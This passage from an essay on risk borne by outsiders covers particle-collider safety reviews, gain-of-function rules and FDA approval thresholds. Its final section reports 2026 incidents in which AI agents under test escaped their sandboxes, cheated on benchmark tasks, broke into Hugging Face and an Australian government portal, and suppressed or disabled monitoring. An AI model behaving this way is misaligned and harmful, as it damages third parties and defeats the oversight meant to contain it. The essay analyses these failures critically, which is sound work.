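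Brookhaven's director asked Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to review the danger. Busza led one of the machine's experiments. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz wrote a second review at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning similar collisions. Both groups reasoned from cosmic rays, which have caused comparable collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or blowing up stars at a noticeable rate. Dar's group concluded that running RHIC for ten years carried at most about a 1 in 50 million chance of catastrophe.

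The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that such limits look much less reassuring as expected losses. There were about six billion people in the world at the time:

**6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths**

At the $10m per life used earlier, that is $1.2bn, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Kent compared the limits with established policy on radiation hazards. Consistency with that policy would require a risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year (one in a million billion), even on very risk-tolerant assumptions and with no value placed on future generations. That is 0.000006 expected deaths a year. The limit from Dar's group corresponds to 12 a year, two million times as many.

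The physicists' defense is that 1 in 50 million was an upper limit rather than an estimate, the largest risk that one line of astronomical evidence, read pessimistically, could not exclude. Busza and colleagues argued that a disaster required four things to be true of strangelets, and they knew of no plausible reason to believe the last two. In 2008 a CERN group reviewing the laboratory's new, more powerful collider added that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the machine's entire research programs. A best estimate of the expected deaths would therefore be far below 120.

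This is a good answer to the number, but it doesn't address Kent's complaint about procedure. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand, research well in advance whether an experiment could stay below it, and include experts with no stake in the experiment when they debated it. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked for CERN, although not on the collider's experiments. They weren't insulated from the risk in the ordinary sense, since they would have died with everyone else. But a physicist's own death would be a tiny fraction of the harm, while the discovery might make their career.

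An argument for safety can also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the total risk has two parts:

**P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose an argument that an experiment carries no risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The total chance of disaster is then one in a billion, or six expected deaths if the disaster would kill six billion people. When the stakes are this high, it is worth paying independent experts to look for mistakes. A panel of residents could not have checked the physics, but it could have insisted that someone from outside do so and helped decide how much risk was acceptable.

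### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties, and a small part of it could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. The usual justification is that it helps scientists predict outbreaks and prepare vaccines. Laboratory workers and neighbors face the first risk from an accident, but an epidemic could reach anyone, so no single city can represent the people exposed in the way that Cambridge more or less could in 1976.

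On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than fourteen months after the order. It bans federal funding for research that aims to produce certain results, such as a more transmissible pathogen, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. Projects that only might produce such a result can still receive federal funding after a review.

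| Who judges | What they do | Their connection to the project |
|---|---|---|
| The lead researcher | States in writing whether the project falls under the definitions | Wants the grant |
| A review group at the same institution, with at least five expert members | Helps to assess a flagged project's risks and benefits | The institution would receive the grant, though members may have no conflict of interest |
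| The federal agency | Checks the researchers' statements | Decides what to fund |
| A single federal review body | Recommends whether a flagged project should go ahead | Members must have no conflict of interest |

The person with the most to lose from saying yes thus makes the first judgment. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), who has long criticized this kind of work, welcomes the responsibility placed on lead researchers. They know their projects best, but Sullivan's worry about scientists with an interest in the outcome applies here too. The federal body may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year but does not have to audit any.

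The penalties give researchers a reason to be honest, because they and their institutions can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a technician who knew that a professor had lied might be able to sue for the kind of reward that Shapira and Zingales want for pollution cases.

The new policy gives outsiders a smaller role than they gained in the 1970s. It only encourages institutions to put local residents on their review groups, while NIH's current guidelines require each biosafety committee to have at least two members from outside the institution. The federal body must include experts in ethics, law enforcement and many scientific fields, but no seat is reserved for the public.

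Applying Kent's arithmetic shows another gap in the policy. Its definition of the potential for a dangerous result excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous virus, the virus then has a 1% chance of escaping, and an escape would kill ten million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, but a reviewer might reasonably consider producing the virus highly unlikely and never calculate that toll.

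Many microbiologists have the opposite concern. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the broad definitions will stop research needed against future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could cause confusion, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports. In August, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun*. Wain-Hobson (2026) replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example in which the dangerous kind had helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine. The request is reasonable, but a ban on new work prevents anyone from finding the first example,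 and reviewers who lose nothing by refusing research can be too cautious.

The system is not yet running. Agencies have until October 18, 2026 to create the federal review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review groups. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have their guidance and reviews in place. The ban does not cover laboratories without federal money, and according to the policy, changing that would take further legislation. The original NIH guidelines had the same gap in 1976 because they did not bind private industry.

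NIH is also replacing those guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would cover hazardous biological research more generally, with comments due by October 19. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they may now keep internal (NIH, 2026). At present, the public can obtain the reports that institutions send to NIH by filing freedom-of-information requests. In return, a single committee member could approve some kinds of lower-risk work on the whole committee's behalf.

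Cambridge may keep the old rules. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), if NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force in the city. If NIH adopts the new policy, Cambridge will have to decide whether replacing the guidelines counts as abolishing them.

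## Drug approval: deciders who do not bear the cost of refusing

Drug regulators, like the federal reviewers of risky virus research, lose little by refusing something useful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, but its reviewers do not profit from the drug and usually do not need it themselves.

If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, journalists can find the victims and the officials responsible, but if it delays a good drug, the people who die in the meantime seem to have died of their disease. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused deformities in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up the American application because she found the safety evidence inadequate, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. She deserved it, but it is hard to imagine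 a comparable scandal over a reviewer who was too slow. The FDA once approved most drugs within a few months, and the Harvard Gazette reports that reviews slowed as the agency added procedures after mistakes such as thalidomide.

The first section described people with a secure supply who ignore what others lose by going without. A healthy regulator can make the same error. With the values used there (s = 0.1 and w = 0.05), a regulator counts 14.5% of the deaths a drug causes, because it gets some of the blame for them, but only 5% of the deaths the drug prevents. It would therefore reject any drug that saved fewer than 2.9 lives for each death it caused.

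### How sure should a regulator be?

A clinical trial can mislead a regulator in two ways. A useless drug may do well by luck and win approval (a Type I error), or an effective drug may do badly and be turned down (a Type II error). For a trial of a given size, a stricter approval threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

By convention, a useless drug may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and an effective one should have about an 80% chance. The FDA has often asked for two successful trials, which makes a false approval much less likely. These conventions are the same for a fatal disease as for a mild one. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what the false-approval rate should be to minimize total harm to patients.

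An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), a working paper with the same title, sets out the method. It assumes that a drug either works or has no benefit and some side effects, with even odds before the trial. The expected harm is then

**½N(c₁α + c₂β) + harm during the trial**

where

- N is the number of patients with the disease;
- α is the chance of approving the drug if it is useless;
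- β is the chance of rejecting it if it works;
- c₁ is the harm to each patient from a useless drug;
- c₂ is the harm to each patient from going without an effective one.

Montazerhodjat and Lo measure harm on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death). They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using national data on the side effects of medical treatment, and set c₂ to the severity of the disease, which combines the deaths and disability it causes. The harm during the trial includes delay, because enrolling each extra participant makes everyone else wait slightly longer for an effective drug. They then compute the trial size and approval threshold that minimize the total harm.

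The model implies that the regulator should approve a drug when the chance that it works, given the trial results, is higher than c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The third column of the table applies this rule, and the other figures come from the working paper.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Approve if the chance that it works exceeds | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
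| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 41% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

The 2019 article gives similar ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer counts as mild here because the severity figures already reflect existing treatments. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that a conventional trial would be ideal for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 to 0.04 and roughly 15,000 to 25,000 patients.

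The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that half of all candidates work. A looser threshold could make this false by attracting worse drugs, according to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023). If a trial costs $50m and approval would bring in $500m, a company testing a worthless drug can expect only $12.5m back at a false-approval rate of 2.5%, so it has no reason to run the trial. At 27.9%, it can expect about $140m. The paper recommends setting the rate at about a quarter of the ratio of trial cost to revenue, which is 2.5% in this example.

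The second assumption is that the harm from rejecting an effective drug equals the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. But the effective drug in the model improves the average patient's result by only an eighth of a standard deviation.

If only one candidate in ten worked, the formula's best threshold for pancreatic cancer would fall from 27.9% to about 8%, with the trial size unchanged. If half the candidates worked but each relieved only a tenth of the burden, it would also be about 8%. With both changes it would be about 1.4%, stricter than the present rule. The case for varying the threshold by disease is strong, but the 27.9% figure depends too heavily on these assumptions to be treated as the right number for pancreatic cancer.

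Regulators are starting to allow more flexibility. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) notes that methods for weighing the two errors are over 60 years old but that drug developers hardly used them until recently. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), draft FDA guidance would let a company and the agency agree in specific cases on a trial without a fixed limit on the false-approval rate. The company would have to justify the design in other ways.

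### Approvals just before the deadline

In 1992, Congress tried to make delay more costly for the FDA. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that fund additional reviewers, and the agency agrees to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

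Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals began to pile up just before the deadlines. Among priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's strongest, and about seven times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with other drugs.

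The FDA has disputed this research since Carpenter published an earlier study in 2008. He corrected that study after the agency pointed out errors. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, severe safety problems had emerged with 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Only about two dozen drugs had such problems, so a few mistakes in the records could change the result considerably. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*, using corrected data and more control variables, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Reviewers may take longest over drugs that worry them, and those drugs could be riskier whenever the FDA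 approves them.

Stronger evidence that haste matters comes from dates unrelated to any particular drug. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths, even after controlling for the disease and for priority status. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports their estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. This estimate does not account for any lives that earlier access saved.

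Regulators in a hurry approve drugs instead of rejecting them. This is surprising because, as Carpenter and colleagues note, a rejection just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company and carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation. Cohen suggests that informal standards reward reviewers for the number of drugs they approve, which is visible immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. He told Pharmaceutical Technology that when a drug is rejected, "you can't run that counterfactual check" to see how many deaths the agency avoided.

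So regulators do not always lean toward refusal. They seem to respond to what their superiors and the public can see, and how soon. Approvals are visible at once and side effects usually later, but deaths from waiting for a drug are rarely visible unless patients organize.

### Did faster approval save lives?

Even if rushed reviews let through some dangerous drugs, faster access may have done more good than harm. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the fee program saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

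But they estimated an economic gain of $18bn to $31bn and converted it to life-years, at what works out to $100,000 each, rather than counting lives saved. Drug companies received $11bn to $13bn of this gain. Patients received $5bn to $19bn, or 50,000 to 190,000 life-years at the same rate. If we count only patients, the benefits of faster approval probably still exceed the harm, but the lowest estimate of the benefits roughly equals the largest estimated loss.

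The painkiller Vioxx alone could reverse the result. Merck sold it from 1999 to 2004 and withdrew it after finding that it raised the risk of heart attacks. A 2005 study led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% were fatal, the lower figure means nearly 39,000 deaths. At about 16 years of life lost per death, the total is about 627,000 life-years, eleven times the maximum loss in the 2005 estimate discussed above.

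A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate as the product of a model built on assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it is evidence against the fee program only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market or restricted its use, which is far from certain. Still, the harm from a few widely used drugs can outweigh the benefits of years of good decisions, so an average over many approvals may be misleading.

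### AIDS patients and the rules for trials

In the 1980s, people with AIDS faced the risks of new drugs and also had the most to lose by waiting for them. The first major trial of AZT began in 1986 and compared the drug with a placebo. Researchers stopped the trial early, when 19 of the 137 patients on the placebo had died, compared with only one of the 145 on AZT. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, but it was expensive and toxic, and patients wanted access to other drugs still in trials.

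Activists objected to how those trials worked. Some protocols barred participants from taking medicines that prevented deadly infections, and a trial that measured survival could not finish until enough people had died. Some patients had their capsules analyzed to find out whether they were on the placebo, or shared their pills with other participants so that everyone received some of the drug. These practices weakened the trials, so researchers also had a practical reason to listen to the activists.

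On October 11, 1988, members of the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They had studied the science and arrived with specific demands. Over the next few years they won several changes:

- **Access outside trials.** From 1989, people who could not join a trial of the drug didanosine could get it through a separate program while the trial continued. More than 20,000 did.
- **Earlier evidence.** In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company could win approval with an early sign of benefit, such as a change in blood cells, if it agreed to confirm the benefit later.
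- **Seats on committees.** Activists joined the committees that planned federally funded AIDS trials.

AIDS activists disagreed about how quickly the FDA should approve new drugs. In 1993 a large European trial, Concorde, found that giving AZT before symptoms appeared did not help people with HIV live longer. The following year the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, urged the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir too quickly and called for a much larger trial. Other activists were furious. Both sides included people who might need the drug, and they disagreed, as statisticians do, about how to weigh the risk of approving a bad drug against the risk of delaying a good one. This is some evidence that people who would bear the consequences of both errors take both seriously.

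By 2010, with effective treatment available, the best false-approval rate for an HIV drug in Montazerhodjat and Lo's table was 2.8%, close to the usual standard. The best rate would have been much higher in 1987, when most patients expected to die. The activists' demands were therefore more reasonable in 1988 than they would be for a new HIV drug now.

Companies now use accelerated approval mostly for cancer drugs. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Only 20 had been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

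When dying patients can try drugs before the evidence is complete, some of those drugs will fail, so ten withdrawals could mean the system was working. But at least nine uses gained regular approval without proof that they helped patients live longer or better. A company already selling a drug also has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. At the end of 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a trial to confirm the drug's benefit be under way before early approval.

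### Who speaks for patients?

The FDA now recruits patients and caregivers to sit on some of its advisory committees and checks them for financial conflicts, although it does not have to follow the committees' advice. It has also held public meetings about particular diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite reports of these meetings as evidence that patients and the agency weigh risks and benefits differently.

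Patient groups also lobby the agency, and many of them take money from drug companies. In 2017 Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported that at least 83% of 104 large American patient groups received industry funding. One campaign, Even the Score, accused the FDA of neglecting women's sexual health after the agency twice rejected flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire. The drug's maker, Sprout, helped fund the campaign. The FDA approved flibanserin in 2015.

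Companies can give to groups that already agree with them, so industry money does not prove that a group has sold its opinion. The money still distorts what regulators hear, because groups that want faster approval can afford more staff and travel. Not all patient groups push for faster approval. Breast Cancer Action and the USA Patient Network, for example, signed the National Center for Health Research's *Coalition follow-up letter to FDA regarding FDA overruling their own scientists*.

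Regulators could ask a sample of ordinary patients what risks they would accept, and so rely less on lobbying. Researchers who used heart-failure patients' stated preferences in the kind of calculation described above found that the best false-approval rate for a hypothetical trial of a new device was 3.2%. That is only slightly looser than the usual 2.5%, so patients' preferences will not always justify a much lower standard. A survey can also include people who are too ill to travel to a hearing, though not those who will develop the disease later.

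### Judging regulators on both errors

A company deciding alone whether its own drug was safe enough to sell would have a strong reason to say yes. Moving the decision to the FDA removes that bias but can add a bias toward refusal, because the agency's reviewers do not need the drug. It makes more sense to have the regulator bear some of the harm caused by refusals than to give the decision back to the company, which would restore the bias toward approval.

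Deadlines do this imperfectly because they penalize delay but not wrong rejections. Rewarding reviewers for each approval would make them too willing to approve drugs. A regulator could instead publish, with each decision, its estimates of the harm from approving the drug and from withholding it, and review both after a few years. Cohen is right that nobody can observe what a rejected drug would have done, but results from a country that approved it can provide a partial check. American officials learned from birth defects in Europe what thalidomide would have done in the United States. They could use the same method to look for good drugs they had held up.

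### When somebody else bears the risk

A dying patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the consequences, good or bad. A looser approval threshold can therefore pass even Morgan-Knapp's strict test, which rules out a risk if anyone exposed to it can expect to lose by it. The argument is weaker when one person needs the drug and another bears the risk.

Thalidomide is again the clearest example. Pregnant women took it to sleep or to relieve nausea, and their children suffered most of the harm. The women would surely have refused it if they had known the risk, but nobody had told them. No representative of people with insomnia could have accepted that risk on the children's behalf.

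The drug later proved useful. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients register with a control program. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The FDA let leprosy patients have the drug and required measures to protect everyone else, rather than asking the patients how much risk to other people they would accept.

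Antibiotics are harder to control in this way because resistant bacteria can spread from a patient who benefits from the drug to people who never took it. A regulator using Isakov and colleagues' method would have to add those people's losses to c₁, and would not learn of them by surveying the drug's users.

The AIDS activists' argument that regulators should always count what people lose when approval is refused applies to every risk. Their argument that patients' willingness to take a chance justified a lower standard of proof does not, because it held mainly when the patients themselves would be harmed by a mistake. DuPont's customers may have wanted Teflon just as sincerely, but they could not accept the risk of kidney cancer on behalf of the people of Little Hocking.

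## AI developers: outsiders harmed by tests and internal use in 2026

Tests at AI companies now pose some risk to anyone with a computer on the internet, not just to people nearby, as DuPont's factory did in Little Hocking. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes Claude, broke into organizations that had no part in the tests. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both companies say the break-ins were unintended, so it is less clear than in DuPont's case whether anyone gave too little weight to the harm.

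### Insiders use the models first

At an AI company, managers and researchers decide which models to train, how to test them and when staff may use them. The company benefits first, often before the public has access. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second. The share of code Claude wrote also does not show how much time staff saved, because someone may still have to check that code.

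Outsiders also benefit from the tests. OpenAI says it measures what a model can do so it can choose the right safeguards before releasing the model to customers. But the model that caused most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Testing it could help the public only by helping OpenAI choose safeguards for a later model.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and AI developers, governments and regulators the most responsible for addressing them. The paper calls this kind of mismatch "a form of moral hazard". It is better described as an opportunity for moral hazard, since only developers' conduct can show whether they acted on it.

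### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks got onto the internet through flaws in OpenAI's test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets, to look for answers.

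OpenAI let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorized message board. California's attorney general said about 700 took part in the attack. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answers by cheating, but assumed the scoring system was stricter than it was.

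The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to this kind of test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing, but the agents also used an account at a third company and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal as intermediate steps.

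The known damage was therefore moderate. It could have been much worse, because many people download models from Hugging Face and a tampered model could have harmed them too.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
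| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the compromised server and resumes the tests | OpenAI's security staff, who had not grasped the importance of the messages |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
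| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 started the investigation. Both accounts are partly true, because the alert did not identify the victim. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

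Unlike DuPont, OpenAI disclosed the harm quickly once it had made the connection, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. OpenAI's more serious failure came earlier, when staff saw agents escaping and the tests continued.

The outside investigation could reveal little about that failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent studying the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, while the published report gives a longer period, starting on June 26. Either way, the investigation left out the warnings in May and the week it took OpenAI to realize what had happened.

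### An Australian Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

Hugging Face employs security specialists and caught the intruders itself. Other outsiders had to wait for the company responsible to tell them.

On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, twelve weeks after the access. That was ten to forty days after OpenAI found out, depending on the date in August. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agents had reached, but the government could have been securing the portal in the meantime. California also alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

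On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced similar incidents, in which its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software published by one model had run on 15 systems and that the incidents went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one at least three months after it happened. Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, to its credit, but OpenAI's announcement had just given every AI company a good reason to check its records.

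### Findings since October

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. By then, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK. The complaint's figure counts losses of control, not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported no more than a third of them.

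The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organizations and published its findings. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other companies have also had such incidents. *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a summary of Fortune's reporting by the Romanian news site Financiarul, puts the total across the leading laboratories above 100.

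In August OpenAI said that under its new safeguards, staff should respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On September 20 an agent in a training run escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. The alert may not have counted as one of the most severe. If it did, the response took about four times as long as the rule allowed.

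Ordinary internal use may create risks too. OpenAI reported in October that agents its staff were using had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the complaint described in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. Nobody has reported harm to outsiders from this, but a company that relies on monitoring to protect outsiders might not know if there had been any.

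### Error or under-weighting?

In the first section's model, the cause could be a low return share (s), little concern for outsiders (w) or an underestimated chance of an accident (q).

Much of the evidence about OpenAI points to a low q. The agents used previously unknown flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested. After the outage in July, staff closed the route they had found and reported the flaw to the software's developer the next day. They treated the episode as a security fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company initially saw even the Hugging Face attack primarily that way. Someone who thinks a server has a flaw will fix it and restart the test, without the investigation they would want first if they thought the agents were looking for ways out.

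The scoring also looks like a mistake. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two coauthors point out that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Such an agent could not lower its mark by trying to cheat. OpenAI had no reason to want agents to cheat, since cheating made its test results useless.

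OpenAI also failed to protect its own systems. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. If the only problem had been that OpenAI cared more about its own losses than other people's, we would expect those systems to have been better defended.

The lack of monitoring is harder to explain as an honest mistake about the odds. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from misusing its models because the filters would have hidden what the models could do, which is a reasonable way to measure a capability. But a second AI system can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without hiding what the agent can do. OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents in this way, but not these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a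 day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test.

OpenAI's paying customers had protection that people affected by its tests did not. DuPont also protected its workers better than its neighbors, but it knew that PFOA was getting out, while OpenAI thought the agents were contained.

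OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all concerned activity on its own systems. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days without setting off an alarm that led OpenAI to it. OpenAI says the agents' later actions against its own infrastructure started the response. This can happen without anyone being callous, because a company naturally builds alarms for the losses it would notice, and it would not notice a break-in at another company. A low return share can therefore also lower q, because the company has less reason to look for harm that will not come back to it.

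A misconfiguration can still result from someone giving too little weight to the harm, because people check their settings more carefully when a mistake would harm them. One way to investigate this is to compare how carefully an AI company guards its model weights, which a competitor could steal and run, with how carefully it checks that a test cannot reach the internet. If it checks the security of its weights much more often, despite similar chances of failure and similar total harm, error alone would be a poor explanation.

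The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI underestimated the danger and paid too little attention to outsiders, not that it knowingly sacrificed them. California alleges that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That may be true, but no document made public so far shows staff weighing harm to outsiders against the cost of a delay, as DuPont's 1984 memo came close to doing.

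### Pauses, a shelved release and an employees' letter

AI companies made some sacrifices to protect outsiders in 2026, which suggests that they gave outsiders' interests some weight. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the Hugging Face attack on July 25. It then paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, held back its largest planned training run and moved staff to safety work. It described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Anthropic said in August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

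These pauses came after the public learned of the attack, when OpenAI faced angry victims, journalists and possible lawsuits, so stopping protected the company as well as outsiders. In late June and early July, when only its staff knew that agents were misbehaving, the tests continued or resumed within days. This suggests that the pauses owed more to a higher s than to a high w. But q had also risen, because by late July OpenAI knew that the agents could do real damage, and that may be a simpler explanation.

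The September pause is somewhat better evidence. The Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI suspended training and other work with its most capable models. OpenAI said it did this because of the escape on September 20, which seems to have done little harm. An indifferent company might have fixed the fault and carried on. But OpenAI was already under close scrutiny, and the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites.

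OpenAI gave up more in late September, when it cited safety concerns and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because a release brings in revenue. This decision is probably the strongest evidence against the view that insiders always keep the benefits and leave the risks to others. How much it protects outsiders is less certain. Canceling a release protects people from misuse by customers, but not from the company's own tests, and the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

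More than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Publicly criticizing the pace of one's own industry can damage a career, so many insiders evidently care about outsiders or fear for themselves.

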